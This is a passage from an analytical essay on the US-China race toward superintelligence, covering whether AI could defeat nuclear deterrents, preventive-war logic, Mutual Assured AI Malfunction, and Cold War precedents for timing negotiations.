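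Bombing an AI programme would probably have the same mixed result. Large data centres are easy to find and much less protected than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under a mountain. But engineers can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, which are easier to hide than uranium. The engineers would also still know how to train another model. The attacks would delay the rival, which would use the time to build somewhere less visible.

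### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents

Unlike any of these targets, China can destroy American cities. But a nuclear arsenal does not prevent every attack. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, points to June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers, although Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. Limited sabotage of Chinese data centres might also go without nuclear retaliation. The risk grows, though, with how much the target values what the attacker wants. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, and still can't make it do what it is determined to refuse. A Chinese government that thought superintelligence would decide its survival would be just as determined to keep frontier AI. If it thought AI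 less important, it could give way more easily, but the United States would have less reason to ask.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove the nuclear obstacle. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if billions of automated scientists and engineers can fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

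He expects this to hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the rest, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a similar list, including a "transparent ocean" where submarines can no longer hide.

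The Gulf War is a less helpful precedent than Aschenbrenner suggests. Saddam Hussein refused an ultimatum to leave Kuwait by January 15, 1991, despite the coalition's superiority, so the coalition had to fight. It also spent weeks hunting the mobile launchers from which Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Although the coalition controlled the air over open desert, the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

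Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to defeat a major nuclear power's deterrent. That deterrent depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive a first attack to devastate the attacker. To remove it, the state leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of the weapons at once, cut the links through which the rival orders a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. Combining these methods would let each one be less complete, but each would still have to work very well. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads and missile defences stopped 90 percent of the remaining 30, three would still get through. No government can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so a president would have to trust that an AI system had found every weapon, and would risk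 losing several cities if it hadn't.

American nuclear planners have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a strike on a rival's nuclear forces can therefore be useful even if a few warheads survive. Most academic specialists reply that even a few are too many. This dispute matters less for forcing a rival to give up advanced AI than for fighting a war that has already begun, because the rival would find it hard to believe that a state would accept losing two cities to close some data centres.

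Submarines are the hardest part of the deterrent to find, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. A single submarine that an attacker misses may carry up to 200 warheads. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans,"* Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise) improves detection, and only gradually. He thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting American missile submarines would cost enormous sums, with a very uncertain result. That conclusion applies less to an American attack on China, whose submarines are noisier and have to pass through narrower waters. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues are more worried, and warn in *Transparent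 Oceans?* that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable".

On land, the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, and driving the real ones faster and at night. It can also bury command bunkers 700 metres down. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government no longer exists. AI will also help the side that hides, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine's sound, and a rival only months behind would have AI capable of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

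Pimpale (2026) makes the best case on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that high costs have kept disarming strikes out of reach and that AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and building weapons by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also keep deaths in the tens of thousands rather than the millions, which would make the threat of a strike more credible.

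Pimpale's figures do not quite support the conclusion. In his example a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. A tenfold saving would only make the two equal, yet he imagines interceptors at $100,000, a hundredfold saving. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70 percent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that for nothing, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. AI can save something there too, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. A much richer leader might also win while paying more per missile than its rival. Pimpale could still be right, but his argument needs larger savings than he has shown. It also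 relies on satellites to find submarines, which Sanchez does not expect to work.

The pace of AI progress could still upset all of these estimates. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether the leader turns new AI into military advantage faster than the rival adapts. They accept that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, could create dangerous periods. Forecasts measured in decades would lose much of their value if AI did decades of research in a year or two. Physical limits would remain, and it would still take time to build satellites and persuade generals to trust them.

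Even a leader with such a window would have trouble using it to coerce a rival. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* finds that the most feasible disarming strike is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of a country's missiles, bombers and launchers are at known bases and only a handful of submarines are at sea. An ultimatum would give up that surprise, and Beijing could use the days before the deadline to send out its submarines, scatter its launchers and put its silos on alert.

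Washington would also have to convince Beijing that the strike would work. If the American advantage were a new way of analysing data its satellites already collect, Chinese commanders might not know about it, and proving it to them would help them hide their forces better. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be more convincing, but building them would take years, and China would see it happening. As Miles Brundage warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

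## What rivals can do before the lead becomes decisive

Before a lead in AI becomes decisive, a rival can attack or sabotage the leader's AI programme, start a crash programme of its own, copy or steal the leader's work, build deterrents that better AI would not defeat, or accept second place and wait. Its choice determines what the leader can still do with its lead. If China had already stolen the best American model, for example, it would have little reason to make concessions in return for access to one. If it had sabotaged American data centres and Washington had retaliated, an American promise of restraint would come too late. Beijing's choice depends in turn on what it expects Washington to do with the lead.

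### When it pays to fight early

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that war can still break out when power is about to shift far and fast, because the rising state cannot commit to honoring that division once it is stronger. In such cases, the state that expects to weaken fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

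In a simplified version of Powell's model, a leader and a rival dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. The rival values next year's unit at d, the following year's at d², and so on, so permanent possession is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). If the rival fights now, it wins with probability q and suffers losses of c either way, so fighting is worth q/(1 − d) − c.

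If the rival waits, the most the leader can give it this year is the whole unit. By next year the rival's chance of winning has changed to r, and the leader has no reason to give it more than it could then get by fighting, which is r/(1 − d) − c. If that amount is negative, the leader can give it nothing, since the rival would sooner go without than fight. The rival therefore fights now if

q/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, r/(1 − d) − c)

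Suppose the discount factor is d = 0.9, which makes permanent possession worth 10, the rival's loss from fighting is c = 1, and its chance of winning a war this year is q = 0.5. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival. If it expects its chance to slip to 0.45 next year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so there is peace. If it expects its chance to collapse to 0.05, a war next year would be worth −0.5, so the leader will offer nothing then, and waiting is worth only 1. The rival therefore attacks, even though the leader has offered it everything it can this year. With these numbers, the rival attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.43.

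Both states would gain if the leader could bind itself to keep sharing equally. Half a unit a year is worth 5 to the rival, while fighting is worth 4, and the leader would also avoid a war. But a year later the rival couldn't enforce the promise.

The harder the bargain the rival expects the leader to drive, the smaller the shift needed to cause a war. The example assumes the hardest possible bargain, so a fall of seven percentage points is enough. In Powell's own example of preventive war, the weakening state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake and both sides are very patient, the shift must then exceed 25 percentage points to cause a war.

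The cost of war matters even more. If c is above 4 in the example, the rival never fights, however far its chances will fall. A nuclear war would cost far more than that in most disputes. But cost in the model is relative to the stake, and a government that thinks its survival is at issue will accept a costlier war. Sabotage is one way to keep the cost down. The saboteur only needs to keep its own chances from collapsing. In the example with c = 1, doing so raises the value of waiting from 1 to 4.15.

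### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage can be a source of stability. In their view, rivals have reason to stop a superintelligence project because a leader that keeps control of the system can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Any state that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

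A rival's sabotage would begin with covert operations to spoil training runs and could extend to cyberattacks and physical damage to data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary, though some leaders might consider them if milder measures failed. In dire circumstances a state might also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as already emerging, but also as something governments should maintain. To do so, they would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement.

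Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose the AI Manhattan Project that the US-China commission recommended to Congress. Rivals could easily find its data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Trying to keep a superpower's spies out would take away much of the speed the United States hoped to gain.

Game theory gives some support to the idea that a threat of attack can keep the peace. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs, in which a state decides whether to invest in weapons that would sharply increase its power. If its rivals can see the decision perfectly, the state doesn't invest, because it knows they would attack if it did, and so there is always peace. Preventive war happens in the model only when rivals are uncertain about what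 the state is doing.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that governments will struggle to observe each other's AI progress as well as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires. Satellite images can help analysts find a data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show whether the engineers inside have found a better way to train models or are already using a stronger one. A rival could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

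Even a well-informed rival would have to decide when to act. Under MAD, each side knows that a nuclear attack will bring nuclear retaliation and that almost anything less will not. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that there is no equally clear line on the way to superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, finds that MAIM does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

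Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two answers to this objection. First, a threat can deter even if the line that triggers it is unclear. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would get one of its aircraft shot down, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never shot any down. Second, a state can start with minor sabotage, such as a cyberattack, to warn the other side that it is nearing the line and leave time to negotiate. But a small attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and why, and much of the appeal of sabotage is that the saboteur can deny it.

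Three RAND researchers published the best-known criticism within days of the proposal, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that each would watch the other with near-paranoia for a moment of danger that nobody can define, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Finally, he argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

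Mazarr also objects that MAIM depends on both governments being able to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape retaliation. He would prefer the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch those programmes closely, stay roughly level, and make their own infrastructure hard to destroy.

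The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than the one about hurrying. To delay superintelligence, a rival would only need to set back the few projects closest to it, rather than destroy every AI facility, and Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated. But several American companies are close to the lead, so stopping one might put another ahead without slowing the country much.

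Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states will be tempted to threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, so they favour measures that make the threats more predictable. This is a good argument for hotlines and for building data centres away from cities, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

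Delaney puts rough numbers on that question. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as its supporters expect. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out such attacks and Washington does not back down, which could lead to a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM is fairly likely to work has to explain why the dangerous outcome would be much less likely than 17 percent.

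### Whether racing invites an attack

MAIM is meant to discourage a race for superintelligence by making sabotage more predictable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack before the project is finished. Chinese leaders might judge that they could keep such a war limited, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

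Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. A rival might not attack if it did not know what superintelligence could do, if the leader kept the project secret, or if the rival thought it could still win. They consider secrecy almost impossible for a project of this size. The other two exceptions fit the present situation fairly well, since China's best models are only months behind and many of its officials seem unconvinced that superintelligence is coming. Both could stop applying later if the American lead grew from six months to several years and Chinese officials came to believe in superintelligence.

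RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that they think the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, a decisive military advantage, and a lasting edge for the first state to develop it.

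Powell's model can explain why the stronger state would be the more likely attacker. A leader whose monopoly is going to end is about to become weaker relative to its rival. Suppose it would win a war today with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up. With the same losses from war and weight on the future as before, fighting is worth 8 to the leader and waiting 4.6. The United States had this incentive from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack, for reasons that the model mostly leaves out.

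China also has alternatives to attacking. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM, suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would slow the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company.

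Mueller warns, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, which may have little to do with how close it really is. He compares a China that expects to lose decisively with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Threats of retaliation are less effective against such a government, because it expects a terrible outcome even if it doesn't attack. Rewards and reassurance can work better, because they make not attacking look less bad.

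### Catching up, copying and other deterrents

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to end the American atomic monopoly. The first Soviet bomb closely followed a design that spies had obtained from Los Alamos. Crash programmes and theft often go together, because a stolen design helps engineers avoid wasting time on approaches that won't work.

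In AI, theft could save a rival even more time, since a finished model is a set of files. Chinese companies already learn from American models by distillation, and smuggled chips have eased their shortage of computing power. But Delaney notes that a state with less computing power might be unable to compete even if its models were identical to the leader's. A thief would also have to keep stealing if the leader's models were improving quickly.

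Whether a rival starts a crash programme may depend on what it thinks the leader would do if the rival held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the decision to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Public talk of winning is more harmful in a trust dilemma, because it can start a race that neither government wanted.

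A rival may also attack because keeping up has become too expensive. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state finds that maintaining enough forces to deter its opponent would cost more over the years than one attempt to remove the threat. A rival that has fallen behind despite a crash programme might be more dangerous than one that never tried, because it has learned that it cannot catch up.

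A rival can also protect itself without trying to reduce the leader's advantage in AI. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, points out in the Perry World House collection that a nuclear power doesn't need missiles to threaten a city. If American missile defences became nearly perfect, China could smuggle small nuclear devices into the United States or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If submarines at sea became easy to find, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, deep inside its own territory, where no American vessel could follow them.

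Fearon expects these countermeasures to preserve deterrence, but some of them would make the world more dangerous. A rival would struggle to guard a bomb hidden near an American port and could easily lose it. If the authorities found the bomb, that could start the war it was meant to prevent. The leader's better defences would have made it little safer.

Economic pressure is less dangerous, and China has used it with some success. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. Within weeks it reached a truce with Washington. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a recent rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had got the United States to loosen a technology restriction, at least for a time,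 though this doesn't mean that rare earths could stop an American superintelligence project.

A government that chooses to wait can still prepare. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put more effort into surviving the outcome of the AI race than into winning it, by building more resilient AI infrastructure and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The advice would suit China at least as well. A rival confident that it could withstand the leader's advantage would have less reason to attack early or to accept the leader's terms.

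### How China has responded so far

China's clearest response to American policy has been to reduce its dependence on American chips. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that the country must become self-reliant in AI and master the chips and basic software behind it. That autumn regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Regulators reportedly made some exceptions early in 2026.

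By turning down better chips, Beijing slows Chinese AI in the short run. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future within two or three years would probably take every chip it could get and worry about dependence later. Beijing seems instead to be preparing for a competition lasting decades, in which Washington could cut off its supplies at any time. Chinese AI companies are in more of a hurry, and several have kept using American chips in overseas data centres.

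China is also building nuclear weapons quickly. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. In the earlier example of a disarming first strike, the increase would raise the number of warheads that get through from three to five. The Pentagon also says China is working towards the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack. If it did so, many of its silos would be empty when American warheads arrived.

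AI is probably not the main reason for China's nuclear expansion. Satellite images showed hundreds of new missile silos in the Chinese desert in 2021, before ChatGPT existed or Washington imposed broad chip controls. Chinese officials have complained about American missile defences for much longer. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, Donald Trump's plan for a national missile shield, as deeply destabilising. The new weapons would still be useful against an American attempt to use AI in a disarming strike.

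In diplomacy, Beijing presents itself as the defender of countries that an American lead would leave behind. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive blocs and using technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the race, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Although these proposals would not limit how capable AI systems may become, they would make it harder for Washington to win support for a nonproliferation regime that kept advanced AI from China, because many developing countries would expect it to restrict them too.

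Xi has described American policy as containment, encirclement and suppression. This familiar accusation concerns trade, technology and alliances, and does not imply that he expects the United States to use superintelligence against China. Mazarr finds that, in most reports of Chinese thinking, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They expect open models to win China influence abroad, and they don't expect China to reach a point of profound disadvantage. In Powell's terms, they expect r to stay close to q, so they see no reason for a preventive attack.

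That assessment rests partly on doubt that current kinds of AI model can lead to superintelligence, which Delaney says is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be caught by surprise, with little time to do anything but submit or take a desperate risk. Their scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but it would leave both governments less time to negotiate if the lead suddenly grew.

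## When to make an offer, and why leaders postpone it

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that Washington should wait to make an offer until it is clear "that the US will decisively win". It would then offer China and other adversaries noninterference and shared benefits in return for nonproliferation and common safety rules. He expects them to agree because they will know that they have lost and that "their only option is to come to the table". He also intends the offer to prevent a last desperate attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

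Aschenbrenner doesn't think an earlier deal could last. A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its dangers will also see that the first state to build it could leave the others behind for good. While the two sides are close, either could sign an agreement, race in secret and win with a few months of cheating. He therefore wants a lead of about two years, roughly three times the present one. He also wants to use part of it for safety, perhaps by slowing down for six months at the critical point. But if the United States paused for six months while China kept going, it would start negotiations with a lead six months shorter.

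It is also unclear how the two governments would know when one of them had won. American officials might believe they were years ahead while Chinese officials, who can't see inside American laboratories, believed the gap was a few months. That moment may never come if the competition has no finish line, as Graylin and an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare both argue.

The right moment for an offer might be very brief, even if both sides could recognize it. China would have to think it had lost the race but still be able to do serious damage. Once it could no longer hurt the United States, it would have nothing to trade, and Washington would have little reason beyond generosity to offer it anything. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that in this period there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". If Beijing had heard nothing about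 terms before then, it would have to decide whether to attack without knowing that an offer was coming.

Steven Adler, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, arrives at a similar sequence in *Contain and verify* (2025). He argues that getting to powerful AI first would not be enough. If China later built a system that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, America would be in danger, no matter how much better its own system was. The United States might have to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities, and then make sure China had given up trying. Adler thinks getting China to yield might take "a truly dominant lead", which he considers far from assured.

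A larger lead would not help Washington verify that China had stopped trying to build AGI. Adler says researchers have barely studied how to confirm that a country is not building AGI, and he wants heavy investment in such methods. They would be equally useful for an early or a late agreement, so Washington has reason to develop them whichever it prefers. Adler also thinks China has its own list of systems it never wants the United States to build. One reader replied that China had no reason to agree to yield, which is a strong objection to a one-sided demand but a weaker one to limits that bind both countries.

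### Why next year looks better

Suppose a deal today is worth 60 to the leader, and a deal next year, when the leader will be stronger, is worth 80. If the leader sees a 30 percent risk of losing everything by waiting, then waiting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, and it should make the offer now. If it puts the risk at 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, and it should delay. The two choices are equally good at 25 percent. Nobody can measure the chance of a Chinese attack or breakthrough closely enough to know whether the risk is above or below 25 percent, so officials who want to wait can usually find an estimate that justifies it.

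The result also depends on how bad failure would be. If the leader could still get a deal worth 30 after a failed delay, waiting at a 30 percent risk of failure would be worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65, and the leader should wait after all. The assumption that failure loses everything is harsh for a trade negotiation but more reasonable for superintelligence, where failure could mean a war or a rival reaching it first.

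A year later the leader faces the same choice. If it now has a deal worth 80 and expects one worth 107 the year after, a 10 percent risk of losing everything makes waiting worth 96, so it delays once more. As long as it expects the terms to improve by a third each year, waiting will always look better by its own estimate. But if the true risk is 30 percent a year, the leader has only a 17 percent chance of getting through five delays without losing everything.

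Domestic politics also makes delay tempting. A president who offers terms to Beijing will face immediate criticism for weakness, while the damage from waiting may fall on a successor. Because nobody has agreed how large a lead is enough, opponents of any offer can say that a little more strength would get a better deal. Advocates of a longer lead sometimes give bargaining power as one of its purposes. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the lead to increase American leverage, and Anthropic has claimed that talks go best from a large lead. The Noahpinion list also recommends faster work on verification technology, which would remove one reason for putting off a deal.

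Meanwhile the rival may attack before its chances collapse, or catch up. It may also stop believing that an offer will ever come. A Chinese government that has heard for five years that the time is not right will probably treat the eventual offer as a trick or a demand for surrender. The leader therefore adds to the risk in the example by waiting in silence.

### Acheson's situations of strength

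American officials faced this choice early in the Cold War. In February 1950, about five months after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, explained to reporters why he was not seeking a general settlement with Moscow. *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (Otago Daily Times, 1950) quotes him as saying that the United States was "creating situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement". His example was the Berlin blockade, which Stalin had lifted once it no longer helped him. Acheson thought agreements with the Soviet Union were sound only when they recorded existing facts.

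Acheson set a very demanding condition for talks. Working agreements would come after the West had "eliminated all of these areas of weakness", according to a State Department official's notes on his speeches, Love's *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (1950). Until then Washington would discuss particular disputes but would not call for a conference, because it expected that only dangerous concessions would produce results. A country with interests all over the world will always have some area of weakness. An agreement would not have ended the build-up either. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1950) records Acheson telling a congressman in March 1950 that the West had to keep its strength even after the Soviets signed, or they would back out. This was a sensible precaution, but it left Moscow with little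 to gain from signing.

Privately, officials expected even less from negotiation. *NSC 68*, the 1950 National Security Council paper that argued for large-scale rearmament, called an early offer of a general settlement "only a tactic". Such an offer would win public support for rearmament and lower the immediate risk of war. The terms would have to look fair to ordinary people, but officials believed Moscow could not accept them without changing its whole system, and expected its refusal to show this. They thought a real settlement could only record progress the West had already made.

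The officials had a serious reason to wait, because they thought the Soviet Union was gaining on the United States. Any deal in 1950 would have reflected that weakness, and a ban on atomic weapons alone would have disarmed the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. They also wrote that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into an agreement. In the example's terms, they valued a 1950 deal at well below 60 and expected rearmament to make a later one far more valuable.

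In *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), the Australian scholar Coral Bell examined the results and concluded that by 1960 the West's negotiating position was "much inferior" to the one it had started with (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested missiles that could reach American cities. Michael Wesley gives her explanation in an essay in Ball and Lee's *Power and International Relations* (2014). NATO's members never raised the forces their plans required, and a hostile mood at home kept John Foster Dulles, who succeeded Acheson in 1953, from holding talks when they would have been most advantageous.

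Bell also argued that the prospect of a loss moves governments more than the hope of a gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their work on loss aversion 17 years later. If Bell was right, a leading state will tend to overvalue the part of its advantage it would give up in a deal and undervalue the safety it would get in exchange.

Historians disagree about whether Acheson ever meant to negotiate. Some take the language of *NSC 68* as proof that he didn't, while others think he was buying time for an alliance too weak to bargain. Historians also disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted and kept any settlement acceptable to the West. Bell's comparison of 1950 with 1960 is strong evidence that the West's position weakened while it waited, but it doesn't show whether a good deal was available in 1950.

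Acheson thought the policy had succeeded. In *The High Price of World Leadership* he claimed that by the autumn of 1952 the Soviet Communist Party had recognised the West's new strength and changed its approach. But he saw the new approach as an attempt to split the Western coalition. By that reasoning, even a milder Soviet policy was a reason to hold firm.

### The Stalin Note

Stalin made an offer of his own on March 10, 1952. The *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952, in German History in Documents and Images) proposed a united Germany with its own armed forces and no limits on its peacetime economy. Foreign troops would leave within a year of the treaty. In return, Germany would join no alliance against any of its wartime enemies and would accept the borders the victors had set at Potsdam in 1945, which left large eastern territories under Polish and Soviet control. At the time,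 West Germany was two months from signing a treaty to put its soldiers into a joint West European army.

The usual roles were reversed here, since the weaker side made the offer and the stronger side had to decide whether to explore it. At the start of May, Washington was considering a meeting with the Soviets in Berlin to find out whether they were sincere about free elections. *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy to Secretary of State* (1952) reports that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, opposed the meeting. He doubted that his cabinet would let him sign the Western treaties during talks, and he worried that the Soviets "might be prepared to make sufficient concessions to justify lengthy negotiations".

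Adenauer was thus more afraid of Soviet concessions than of a Soviet refusal. The West's build-up was meant to prepare it for negotiations, but it was now avoiding them to protect the build-up. McCloy thought Adenauer's alternative, a list of questions for Moscow, would look "too much like fencing". Ernst Reuter, the mayor of West Berlin, on balance favoured a meeting. The Western governments exchanged notes with Moscow until September, mostly about how to hold free elections, and never met the Soviets to discuss the offer.

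Adenauer believed that Stalin wanted to blame the West for the division of Germany, and most historians now agree with him, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*. A few still think the West missed a real opportunity. A meeting would have produced better evidence of Stalin's intentions at the time, though the delay might have led the West to lose its treaties.

Both sides can cite the outcome. The French parliament rejected the joint army in 1954, but West Germany joined NATO the following year. In 1990 Germany reunited inside NATO, on far better terms than Stalin had offered. Adenauer's defenders can fairly call that a success for waiting, but it took 38 years, and East Germans spent nearly all of them under a dictatorship. A leader in AI can't assume its advantage will last as long as West Germany's did.

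### Missiles with several warheads

Around 1970 the United States had a clear lead in a weapon that its rival would probably copy. In August 1968 it had begun flight tests of missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to monitor from abroad, and would probably have kept the Soviets from building a weapon they could trust.

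Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms control talks that began in 1969, urged Richard Nixon to consider a halt to MIRV testing. Nixon let the tests go on. In the spring of 1970 his negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but attached a demand for inspections on Soviet territory that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up. Neither side pressed for a compromise, and the first American MIRVs entered service that June.

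The arms agreement of 1972 put no limit on the new warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own the next year, so the American lead had lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the heaviest, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. By the end of the decade, American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world."

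Nixon may not have been able to get a ban on MIRVs. Some historians think the American proposal was designed to fail, and that a ban on tests alone might have interested Moscow. Others doubt that the Soviets would have accepted any agreement that left them permanently behind in a technology the Americans had already tested. Nixon also had a military reason to keep MIRVs, because many warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building. The 1972 treaty limiting those defences removed much of that reason, but by then the missiles were in service and the Pentagon did not want to give them up.

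Something similar could happen in AI. A leading state might see little reason to limit a dangerous capability that only it has, and by the time its rival catches up, both militaries may depend on that capability.

### Reagan and the INF Treaty

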